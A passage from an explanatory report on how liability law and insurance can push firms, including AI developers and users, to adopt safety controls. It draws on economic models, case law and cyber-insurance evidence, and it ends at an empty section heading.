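In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives drive a dangerous race but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that every company observed could help the leader stay ahead, so a self-interested proposal might look the same as a sincere one. Amodei's November essay partly answers this objection by asking for legislation, including compulsory audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on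 AI that improves itself. Unlike a pledge, a law could penalize developers that raced, but legislators would still need advice from people who don't work for the companies.

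## Liability: making firms pay for the harm they cause

If the invented bank's loan files leaked, its customers would lose $15 million, none of which would appear in the bank's accounts. Liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, can make the bank pay for some of that loss. The table shows the results of the same investment formula at different levels of compensation.

| Share of their losses that customers recover | Bank's best spending | Chance of a leak | Customers' expected loss before compensation |
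|---|---|---|---|
| None | $216,000 | 6.3% | $949,000 |
| 10% | $261,000 | 5.5% | $832,000 |
| 50% | $400,000 | 4.0% | $600,000 |
| All | $532,000 | 3.2% | $474,000 |

If customers recover all their losses, the bank does best by spending the amount that is also best for everyone. If they recover only 10%, for example because one in five makes a claim and gets half of the loss back, liability closes only about a seventh of the gap. Partial compensation can still matter, since recovering half of the losses closes more than half of the gap.

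### Strict liability and negligence

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) compares two basic liability rules. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm it causes. Under the negligence rule, which is far more common, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require.

In the simplest model, strict liability and negligence both lead firms to take the right amount of care. Under strict liability a court has to observe only the harm, while under negligence it must also work out how much care the firm should have taken and how much it did take. If courts often get this wrong, firms may take more care than they should, to avoid being wrongly found negligent. Judges have few earlier cases to help them decide how closely a bank, for example, should supervise an AI agent.

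Negligence liability also does little to limit how much a firm uses a risky technology. A bank that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the leaks that still happen, so it has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to give the AI ten more tasks.

### Why firms pay for only part of the harm

Victims often can't tell who harmed them. A victim of identity theft may have given the same details to a dozen companies, and a rejected job applicant may not know that an AI read the application. Courts could make up for the missing claims by raising damages in the claims that victims do bring. Shavell shows that if a firm has a probability q of having to pay, damages of 1/q times the harm restore the right incentive. If the bank had a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, damages for its $15 million of harm would need to be $150 million.

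A penalty that large runs into the firm's ability to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzes firms whose potential harm exceeds their assets. If the bank could pay at most $40 million, a one-in-ten chance of paying it would amount to $4 million in expected damages, and the bank would spend about $324,000 rather than $532,000. (Insurers may also pay the damages on a firm's behalf.)

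Lawsuits are expensive, too. According to estimates Shavell cites, the two sides and the courts spend a dollar or more for each dollar victims receive. Small harms may therefore go unpunished even when they are easy to prevent. Suppose a firm can prevent a certain $500 loss by spending $5, but suing costs $2,000. Nobody sues, so the firm doesn't spend the $5. Class actions, in which many victims sue together, partly solve this problem.

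Contracts can remove liability altogether. Software licences usually disclaim responsibility for defects, and Moore notes that software companies have long avoided liability for security flaws. A contract between a bank and its AI supplier doesn't bind the bank's customers, but their easiest claim is usually against the bank. The bank may then have to pay for a flaw that only the supplier could have fixed.

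Making suppliers pay for all the damage might not be the best solution either. *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015) models a software company that can spend money on preventing attacks or on finding bugs later, and expert customers who can protect themselves once they hear about a bug. In the model, a company that is liable for all the damage spends too little on prevention and too much on finding bugs, because it ignores the effort its customers make to protect themselves. Partial liability combined with a minimum security standard can produce the best outcome.

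### Liability or regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Firms usually know their own risks better than a regulator does, which favors liability, but regulation has the advantage when harm is widely spread or hard to trace.

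Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned most of this into mathematics. A firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where p(x) is the probability of an accident, q the chance of a lawsuit if there is one, h the harm and y the firm's assets. The regulator can't see each firm's h, so it has to set one minimum level of care for everyone.

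Suppose an accident would do $8 million of harm to outsiders at half of all firms and $32 million at the other half. It would not harm the firms themselves, and all of them could pay for the damage in full. Spending on protection reduces their risk at the same rate as it does for the bank. The ideal spending on protection is $300,000 for each of the less dangerous firms and $700,000 for each of the others. The table shows the average cost per firm, including both protection and expected harm. The lowest possible average is $1.1 million.

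| Chance that victims sue | Liability alone | One rule for all firms | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1,400,000 | $1,165,000 | $1,165,000 |
| 50% | $1,173,000 | $1,165,000 | $1,149,000 |
| 75% | $1,112,000 | $1,165,000 | $1,108,000 |

If the regulator sets one spending minimum for all firms, the best is $532,000, which is too much for the less dangerous half and too little for the more dangerous half. If victims sue half the time, liability alone gets the more dangerous firms to spend $466,000. The regulator can then lower the minimum to $300,000, which suits the less dangerous firms, and rely on lawsuits for the others. If victims sue only a quarter of the time, liability is too weak to allow this, and combining it with a minimum is no better than using the minimum alone.

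By this reasoning, regulation works better than lawsuits for AI hiring tools, because few rejected applicants will sue. Lawsuits should work better for a payroll assistant that miscalculates wages, since employees notice the mistake and know whom to blame.

Moore is more pessimistic about cybersecurity. Regulation works badly when the regulator knows little about the harm or isn't sure what the minimum standard should be, and liability works badly when firms escape lawsuits or can't pay damages. Moore thinks all of these conditions often hold in cybersecurity. Most seem to hold for AI as well.

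### Disputed cash-machine withdrawals

In the United States, the bank bears the burden of proof when a customer disputes a withdrawal. This rule began with a case in which the court believed a customer over the bank's experts, and the Federal Reserve then wrote it into its regulations. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* reports that false claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, and that the rule encouraged banks to adopt encryption and video cameras.

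British banks told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying, mistaken, or the victims of friends or relatives. This made it safer for staff to steal, and because the banks kept no central record of complaints, they couldn't see patterns in the fraud. Many disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home, which the banks took as a sign of the customer's carelessness, although card theft by staff at the local branch would produce the same pattern.

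Litigation brought out some information the banks had not volunteered. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two in three million transactions. As hundreds of customers sued, the official figure rose in stages to one in 34,000, about 44 times as high. Anderson, who was advising the customers, guessed that the true figure was about one in 10,000. That guess deserves some caution because of Anderson's role, but the revised official figures came from the banks' side.

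Liability didn't make every American bank careful. By late 1990, only about 300 of the at least 1,000 banks that processed their own transactions had installed the recommended hardware for protecting PINs. The comparison with Britain also doesn't separate the effect of liability from other causes, because no rule changed at a known date. But Anderson's account of unpunished staff and ignored complaints shows how the British rule could have led to fraud.

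### Chip cards in American shops

American card networks changed their liability rules on October 1, 2015. Until then, the bank that issued a card generally paid for counterfeit fraud in shops. Afterwards, the shop paid if the card had a chip but the shop had no terminal to read it. The bank still paid if both the bank and the shop had adopted chips, or if neither had.

Shops adopted the terminals, but not immediately. eWeek's *Retail, Certification Delays Slow Chip-Card Changeover* describes an early survey in which 44% of merchants had chip terminals but only 29% used them to read chips. Some had decided that fraud would cost less than upgrading. A convenience store with an average sale of $6, for instance, stood to lose little to fraud. Visa (2019) counted 392,000 American locations accepting chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million in June 2019.

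The effect on fraud is less clear than the effect on adoption:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person credit and debit payments using a chip | Under 5% (2015) | Nearly 90% (2022) |
| In-person fraud, all cards | $3.68 billion (2015) | $2.91 billion (2016) |
| Remote fraud, all cards | $3.40 billion (2015) | $4.57 billion (2016) |
| Counterfeit debit fraud on Visa, Mastercard and Discover, per $100 spent in person | 9.0 cents (2015) | 9.1 cents (2021) |
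| Counterfeit debit fraud on networks that traditionally use PINs, per $100 spent in person | 3.2 cents (2015) | 1.7 cents (2021) |

The totals for all cards come from *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018), and the chip shares and debit card rates come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Visa's own figures are much more favorable. By March 2019, counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at merchants that had fully upgraded and by 62% at all American merchants. The 62% figure is the better measure of the policy because criminals could move from upgraded merchants to the rest.

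Visa's figures include credit cards and stop in 2019, which may explain part of the disagreement. The Kansas City Fed also had to assume how its sample of banks' transactions divided between shops and online purchases. It suggests that criminals got around the chip by copying a card's magnetic stripe onto a fake with a deliberately damaged chip, so that the terminal reads the stripe instead. A chip without a PIN also does little to stop someone from using a stolen card. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, fraud with lost or stolen debit cards rose from 1.6 to 4.5 cents per $100.

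Some fraud probably moved online. Figures from Gerdes and colleagues imply that remote spending grew by about 11% between 2015 and 2016. If remote fraud had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about $3.8 billion. It actually reached $4.57 billion, and the difference of roughly $0.8 billion is almost exactly the amount by which in-person fraud fell. But remote fraud was already rising before chips arrived. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, finds that the remote fraud rate for debit cards on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks rose by more than 2 cents per $100 in the two years before the change and by less than 2 cents in the two years after.

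The shift was clearer in Britain. Moore and Anderson (2012), in *Internet Security*, report that when British banks began to require PINs in shops, fraud in shops fell while online fraud and fraud at overseas cash machines "skyrocketed". The banks had expected smaller losses of both kinds, and many responded by giving customers devices that check a PIN at home.

The 2015 change is the best evidence here that liability can make firms adopt a control, because it had a fixed date and put the cost on whoever lacked a specific device. But it doesn't isolate the effect of liability, because banks were issuing chip cards at the same time, which made terminals more useful. Gas stations had until October 2020 to upgrade, so comparing them with other shops before then would be a better test.

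The change also shifted fraud losses toward merchants, who bore a significantly higher share afterward (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018). In 2021, merchants on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks lost 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person debit fraud, and issuing banks lost 4.3 cents. Cardholders lost 2.5 cents, although neither the law nor the networks' rules on their liability had changed.

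Chip terminals had advantages that few AI controls share. A bank could see each fraudulent payment and identify the shop, the networks had a routine process for charging the loss back, and everyone knew which device to buy.

### Data breaches and software licences

Lawsuits over data breaches lack most of those advantages. Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti studied more than 230 federal breach lawsuits from 2000 to 2010 and found that the odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times as high when people had lost money, and one-sixth as high when the firm had offered free credit monitoring. A firm could therefore reduce its legal risk by offering monitoring after a breach, even if it had done nothing to prevent the breach.

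American courts also require a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could claim damages for the error. People whose data criminals have obtained, but who have not yet lost money, may have similar difficulty claiming damages.

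Even a large settlement can be small for each victim. After criminals stole data on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, the company agreed in 2019 to provide up to $425 million to help them, or less than $3 each. Studies of who gets sued can't show whether lawsuits improve security, because breached firms may improve in response to the lawsuit, the bad publicity or the breach itself.

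The record on software licences is even less informative, because software companies have seldom had to pay for security flaws. Microsoft invested heavily in the security of Windows without the threat of liability, although Moore concedes this was easier once it dominated the market. Moore opposes making developers liable for every flaw, because that would slow innovation and could scare off students who contribute to free software, and because even careful companies can't find every bug. Moore would rather require companies to show that they test their software adequately.

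### Safe harbours

A safe harbour gives firms that follow a recognized standard a legal defence or a reduced penalty. Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, offers businesses a defence against claims that their poor security caused a data breach. To use it, a business must maintain and follow a written security program that reasonably conforms to a standard such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. The defence covers negligence and similar claims but not breach of contract. Utah and Iowa have similar laws, while Connecticut's protects firms only from punitive damages.

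In theory, freeing firms from claims if they meet a standard can achieve a lot even when liability is weak. If customers recover 10% of their losses, the bank spends $261,000 under ordinary liability, but it would spend up to about $434,000 to meet a standard that freed it from those claims entirely. Spending the full $532,000 would be worthwhile for the bank only if customers recovered at least 19% of their losses.

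This works only if the standard requires real protection. Suppose the bank could qualify with $20,000 of paperwork that reduces no risk. It would buy the paperwork and cut its useful spending from $261,000 to $216,000, so the law would make customers less safe.

Evidence of uptake is scarce because Ohio keeps no register of firms that rely on its law, and a firm uses the defence only after someone has sued it. A business with a NIST-based program may also have built it to satisfy its customers. So nobody can easily tell how many programs exist because of the law, let alone whether they prevented breaches.

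Online payments are a discouraging comparison. American merchants generally pay for online card fraud, but on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, the bank bears the loss if the merchant verified the shopper through 3D Secure. Despite this clear legal reward for using a specific control, Hayashi notes that adoption has been narrower in the United States than in Britain, Australia or the EU. One likely reason is that some shoppers abandon a purchase when it requires an extra step, and a lost sale can cost the merchant more than fraud does.

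A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognized framework. A company can also have a defence if it uncovers the violation through testing. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence's value to a company depends on the risk of a state penalty. Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered a similar defence to firms that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but legislators postponed the act before it took effect.

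### Who pays for harm from AI in late 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and they can't avoid that liability by contract. Courts can order them to disclose evidence and, if a product is so complex that proving the case would be excessively difficult, can presume that it was defective or that the defect caused the harm. These provisions address two of the usual obstacles to liability, untraceable causes and disclaimers.

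The directive covers only some kinds of harm, however. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data files, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss. A rejected loan applicant would therefore get nothing from it, and a bank that uses another company's AI usually wouldn't be liable as its manufacturer anyway.

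A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped in some of those cases by making it easier to prove that negligence with AI had caused harm. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims in those cases still depend on national law, which varies by country.

In the United States, courts are mostly applying existing law to AI. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against older candidates, among others. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that the case could proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers using the software. In 2025 the judge let the age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants too. That makes it easier for people with small or uncertain individual losses to bring a claim, though Workday may still win.

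In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge allowed product liability claims to proceed in 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in early 2026. The case ended without a verdict, which left other developers without a ruling on how much care the law requires.

The largest payment came from a copyright settlement. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies. Copyright law sets minimum damages for each work, so authors don't have to prove what they lost. Victims of an inaccurate or biased AI system can seldom claim damages without such proof.

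The Federal Trade Commission can act even when no victim sues, using its power over unfair and deceptive practices. It has used that power since 2005 against companies with poor data security, such as the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, including for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. An investigation can therefore influence a company before anyone has shown that it broke the law.

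Attempts to override state law make it harder for firms to predict their liability. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but a firm that expects a court to strike down a law has a reason to delay complying with it.

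### Duties that apply before anyone is harmed

A regulator can enforce a direct legal duty even if victims never find out who harmed them. A rule requiring the bank to spend $532,000 instead of $216,000 would leave it about $158,000 worse off, so the bank will comply if the expected fine for breaking the rule is larger than that loss. A $1 million fine is enough if the regulator catches at least 16% of the banks that break the rule, and a $10 million fine is enough if it catches at least 1.6%.

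The EU's data protection regulation, GDPR, combines rules with liability, as Shavell's model usually recommends. It requires safeguards before any harm occurs, allows fines for the most serious violations of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher, and gives victims a right to compensation. In the AI Index survey, 60% of organizations named GDPR as an influence on responsible AI, more than named any other influence.

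This suggests that legal duties get managers' attention, but it doesn't show that GDPR caused firms to adopt working AI controls. The regulation has applied since 2018 and covers almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, so many respondents would have named it even if it had changed little about their use of AI.

Rules can also lead firms to produce paperwork without improving protection. A 1999 American law requires banks to protect customer information, and regulators implemented it mainly by requiring written security programs and procedures for managing risk. Such rules are easy to check and don't become outdated as quickly as technical requirements. But Moore judged in 2010 that security based on compliance was "at best a qualified failure", given the poor state of cybersecurity. If an AI rule requires only that a person approve each credit letter, the bank can comply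 even if its officers spend four seconds on each one. A stricter regulator could insert letters with deliberate mistakes and count how many the officers catch.

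## Insurance: premiums and conditions as a source of control

A firm that may have to pay for harm often buys insurance against it. If the invented bank insures itself against leaks of its loan files, the insurer bears the cost of a leak and has a reason to care what clerks paste into the AI assistant. It can also question the bank before agreeing to cover it, which the bank's customers can't do. A firm that owes its victims nothing has no reason to insure against harming them, so some threat of liability has to come first, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) pointed out to a California working group on AI policy.

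### What an insurer can do

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can regulate safety and that in some areas they do it better than governments. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a shorter version of their article, explains how insurers do this.

Before selling a policy, an insurer can screen applicants with a questionnaire or site visit and reject the worst. It can charge careful firms less. Unlike a legal rule, a discount leaves the choice to the firm, so firms that can adopt a control cheaply will do so and the rest will pay the higher premium. An insurer can also make a control a condition of cover, or send people to inspect and advise, as pollution insurers do when they send engineers to see how a landfill is built.

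After an incident, the insurer can require the firm to limit the damage and can choose the lawyers and repairers. Checking every answer on an application form in advance is expensive, so insurers often check a firm's answers only after it makes a claim, and they can cancel the policy if an important answer was false.

An insurer could also test the bank's officers as a strict regulator might, by putting deliberate mistakes in credit letters, and charge the bank a higher premium if the officers missed too many.

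### When the premium rewards a control

Moral hazard weakens a firm's incentive to adopt controls. Suppose a control costs a fully insured firm $40,000 a year and cuts its expected insured loss by $60,000. The firm gains only if the insurer lowers its annual premium by more than $40,000.

| Share of the saving passed on | Fall in the premium | Firm's gain from the control |
|---|---|---|
| All | $60,000 | $20,000 |
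| Half | $30,000 | −$10,000 |
| None | $0 | −$40,000 |

The firm will adopt the control only if it keeps at least two-thirds of the $60,000 saving. Without insurance it would have kept the full amount and adopted the control, so a policy with a fixed premium removes a good reason to be careful.

A firm has more reason to adopt a control when it must pay part of each loss. If it pays 40% of its losses and the insurer passes on half of its own saving, the firm saves $24,000 in losses and $18,000 in premiums, just enough to justify the control. Insurers can also adjust premiums based on a firm's past claims, as they do for drivers. In a simulation in *A Bonus-Malus Framework for Cyber Risk Insurance and Optimal Cybersecurity Provisioning* (2021), such premiums led the insured firm to adopt a control and raised the insurer's profit.

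An insurer could buy the control for the firm, spending $40,000 to save itself $60,000. But if the saving is spread evenly over three years and the firm changes insurers after the first, the insurer that bought the control recovers only $20,000 and loses the other $20,000.

Insurers that can't tell which firms have controls also face adverse selection. If half of all firms are careful and have expected losses of $40,000, and the rest have expected losses of $100,000, an insurer must charge everyone at least $70,000 to break even. If the careful firms won't pay that, they drop out, and the premium rises to $100,000.

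An insurer that covers connected firms can have a better incentive to reduce risk than any one of them. The two firms with connected AI systems could get stuck without controls because neither gained by investing alone. An insurer that covered both would expect $740,000 in claims without controls and none with them, so it would insist on controls at both firms even if it had to pay the $160,000 itself. If the firms have different insurers, the problem returns. In Shim's model, however, insurance makes connected firms underinvest even more in protection against viruses and other untargeted attacks.

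### Boilers, workplaces and operating rooms

The classic case of insurers improving safety is the steam boiler. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut in 1866, a year after exploding boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,100 people. It sold inspection and insurance together, and an owner who ignored the inspectors risked losing cover. Boiler explosions became much rarer over the following decades, but better steel contributed, as did the stricter laws that followed an explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, which killed 58 people. Nobody can say how many explosions the inspectors prevented. AI assistants are also harder to inspect than boilers, because a supplier can update them a week after the inspection.

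The evidence on workers' compensation is better. Most American states require employers to carry insurance that pays injured workers regardless of fault, and a larger employer's premium depends on its own past claims. Economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that job fatality rates would be over 20% higher without the system. The Cato Institute's article reports that claims-based pricing improved safety mainly at larger firms. This fits the premium example, since a small employer's premium barely changes with its own record. Figures on nonfatal injuries are harder to interpret because an employer can keep its premium down by discouraging claims.

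Anaesthesia is the favourite example of people who write about AI insurance. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, in which doctors read insurers' files on finished malpractice cases to find out what had gone wrong. Many patients had died or suffered brain damage because nobody noticed in time that they were short of oxygen, and better monitors would have prevented many of those injuries. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) credits the project with helping to sharply reduce deaths.

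Sources disagree about how sharply anaesthesia deaths fell. A popular account has them falling from about 2 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 200,000 or fewer, but a 2002 study by the anaesthetist Robert Lagasse put the rate at about 1 in 13,000. The society also adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986, before the project had published its main findings. Premiums played little part in the project itself. The insurers contributed by opening their files, and the doctors worked out what to change.

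### The dispute over regulation by insurance

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers regulate much. They accept that insurers fight moral hazard, but argue that insurance created it. The firm in the premium example would have adopted the control without insurance, so a well-designed policy that gets it to adopt the control only restores the precaution that insurance had discouraged. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists other complaints from the doubters: insurers underprice risk to win customers, fail to coordinate, and sometimes encourage box-ticking or the hiding of information.

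Both sides can be right about different firms. Insurance can make a firm safer only if the firm would have been too careless without it. Ben-Shahar and Logue think this is common, because firms often don't know which precautions work and insurers have the claims data to tell them. Trout adds that firms may also be too careless because their founders are overconfident, they are racing for market share, or they are too poor to pay for the harm they cause.

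The last of these matters most for very large losses. The owners of the company worth $20 million, with a 1% chance of causing a $500 million loss, did best when it spent about $41,000 on protection. An insurer covering the full $500 million would want the company to spend about $607,000. But the company would never choose to buy that much cover, because the premium would be at least $700,000 even after the extra spending, while the owners' expected loss without insurance was only $200,000.

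Trout therefore favors a law that requires the major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialized insurer that they own together. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the article. The proposal relies on the insurer being able to judge a developer's safety, which has proved hard even with ordinary computer systems.

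### Cyber insurance

Twenty years ago, people had much the same hopes for cyber insurance as they now have for AI insurance. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, an early paper, predicted that lower premiums would reward firms for better security. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened a roundtable on how to grow the market, for much the same reason.

Early cyber insurers relied mostly on questionnaires. In *Mapping the Coverage of Security Controls in Cyber Insurance Proposal Forms* (2017), Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues compared 24 forms with two standard lists of security controls and found that the forms fell well short of them. Pricing was cruder still. For *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues read the policies and price schedules that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate,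 others adjusted it for a firm's size and industry, and only the more sophisticated schedules took account of the firm's security.

According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), most insurers still set premiums mainly by a firm's revenue and industry. A firm that improves its security therefore gets little or no discount, which puts it near the bottom row of the premium table. *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (Woods and Moore, 2020) argues that the market itself limits what insurers can demand. An insurer that demands more than its rivals may lose customers.

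Ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020. Insurers had not predicted this, and responded by raising prices, reducing cover and demanding specific controls. According to the broker Marsh, American prices were 130% higher in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. The best-known control insurers demanded was multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

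Some insurers enforced their requirement for multifactor authentication (MFA). In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had said it used MFA, but according to Travelers, it used MFA only on its firewall, not on its servers. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The case is a strong warning to other firms, but the cancellation came after the attack and left a customer that had paid for insurance without coverage.

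Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication (MFA) standard. Trout and colleagues also see this as progress, but think insurers could have spread MFA much earlier and reduced ransomware losses if they had agreed on minimum requirements before attacks surged. Software companies and regulators were also promoting MFA at the time, so it is unknown how many firms adopted it because of insurance.

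Cyber insurance prices have been falling since 2023 as insurers compete for customers again. Trout and colleagues warn that such competition weakens insurers' ability to insist on good practice. Insurers still seem to require multi-factor authentication (MFA) as a minimum. It is less clear whether they check it more carefully than before, and a firm can use MFA for most accounts while forgetting the old ones that attackers look for.

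Insurance also pays for only part of the damage. Trout and colleagues report that it covers 28% of the losses from the average breach at an insured business, and between 1% and 10% of cyber losses overall. They also put total cyber losses in the tens of trillions of dollars, which is inconsistent with the 1% to 10% range, because even 1% of $10 trillion is $100 billion, more than six times the $16 billion that insurers worldwide collect in cyber premiums.

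### Whether insured firms are safer

If insured firms suffered fewer attacks than others, this would not prove that insurance made them safer. Suppose half of all firms use MFA and have a 2% yearly chance of a ransomware attack, and the other half have a 6% chance. If an insurer accepts only firms with MFA, its customers will be attacked a third as often as the firms it rejects, even if no firm changed anything to get insured.

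Selection can also work the other way, because firms may buy insurance instead of improving their security. *Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023) used security scores for listed companies and found that some managers who saw a risk strengthened their defences, while others bought insurance and held more cash.

Marsh's *MythBusters* (2026), a study with the University of St. Gallen, handles selection bias better than a simple comparison of insured and uninsured firms can. It used more than ten years of data on Marsh clients with under $1 billion in revenue, grouped firms whose risk had followed similar trends, and compared those that later bought cyber insurance with those that didn't. It found no evidence that buying insurance made a ransomware attack more likely.

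Marsh, which sells insurance, uses its subtitle to reassure readers that buying insurance "Doesn’t Change Your Risk of an Attack". This is less reassuring for anyone who hopes that insurers act as regulators, but it may be too pessimistic. A firm that installs MFA to qualify for a policy does so before buying it, so matching firms on their earlier risk could hide some of the benefit. Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that there is none.

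The study counted attacks but not their cost, where an insurer's help after an incident should matter most. In the model in *Cyber Insurance and Risk Management* (Hui, Hui and Yue, 2019), insurance leads firms to do less to prevent incidents and more to limit the damage. A modeled firm accepts less risk overall if its policy covers fewer kinds of events but pays more for each. Limiting damage can be valuable. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* mentions that Capital One detected its breach within 12 days, compared with an average of 297 days in other incidents, and could respond quickly.

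### Silent coverage and the new AI exclusions

In September 2026, most business insurance policies still neither named nor excluded losses caused by AI, an arrangement known as silent AI coverage (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). This silence often favors the policyholder. *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, from the law firm Jones Day, explains that employment insurance may cover claims over a biased AI hiring tool and that courts read exclusions narrowly. But an insurer that never asked about AI has not charged for the risk, so it gives the policyholder no reason to reduce it.

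Insurers are now starting to exclude AI explicitly, as they did with hacking losses about twenty years ago. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies:

| Form | Claims excluded if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
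| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, which includes defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies for products and completed work |

Even a small connection to AI may trigger them. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and nothing else on the job. These forms pose less risk to the bank, because general liability policies already seldom cover purely financial losses such as those from a faulty credit letter.

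The number of policies that contain the exclusions is unknown. Rosanes reports that an insurance marketplace, Trades Coverage, counted 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. A later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), cites the same count, but its headline describes the filings as policies. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion in one state, and the insurer might then add it to every policy there or to none.

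AIG filed for an AI exclusion but said it had no plans to use it, according to the CSIS think-tank report *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. In July 2026, someone at Verisk who helped write the AI exclusion forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Policyholders will learn whether their own insurer has added an exclusion when they renew.

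The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for insurance policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation could be enough. It also excludes claims about the firm's own AI policies and procedures, so a firm can't protect its insurance by writing better ones. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by another law firm, Fenwick, warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, which could leave a single AI failure uncovered by any of them.

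CSIS reproduces a table of 14 AI risks and eight types of business insurance in which 90 of the 112 combinations are marked "Excluded". A firm needs only one of the eight types to cover each risk, so firms are less exposed than that count suggests.

### Specialist AI policies

Firms can now buy insurance that explicitly covers AI, but the policies are small and insurers require very different amounts of proof. CSIS describes most of the policies listed in the table.

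| Insurer | What it offers | What it checks or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Pays if an AI system performs worse than an agreed level | A measurable target, such as an error rate |
| AXA XL | Covers some AI risks in its cyber policy | The firm must develop or run its own generative model |
| Beazley | Makes AI governance part of its underwriting | Answers to a set of questions about governance |
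| Testudo | Covers lawsuits over generative AI | No invasive audits |

Munich Re's approach comes closest to assurance, because someone has to measure how well the system works. It works better for a model that screens mortgage applications than for an assistant whose risks depend on how staff use it. The bank couldn't use AXA XL's cover for another company's assistant. Testudo advertises that it doesn't require audits, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, and busy customers will probably see that as an advantage. But an insurer that doesn't inspect firms can't reward them for controls that only an inspection would reveal.

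AIUC insures firms for up to $50 million, and auditors test companies against the standard it has published for AI agents. Armilla, another specialist, offers up to $25 million. Ordinary cyber questionnaires may be of little use for assessing AI risk. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally founded a company that sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so the exact figure warrants some caution.

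### Does an exclusion make a firm more careful?

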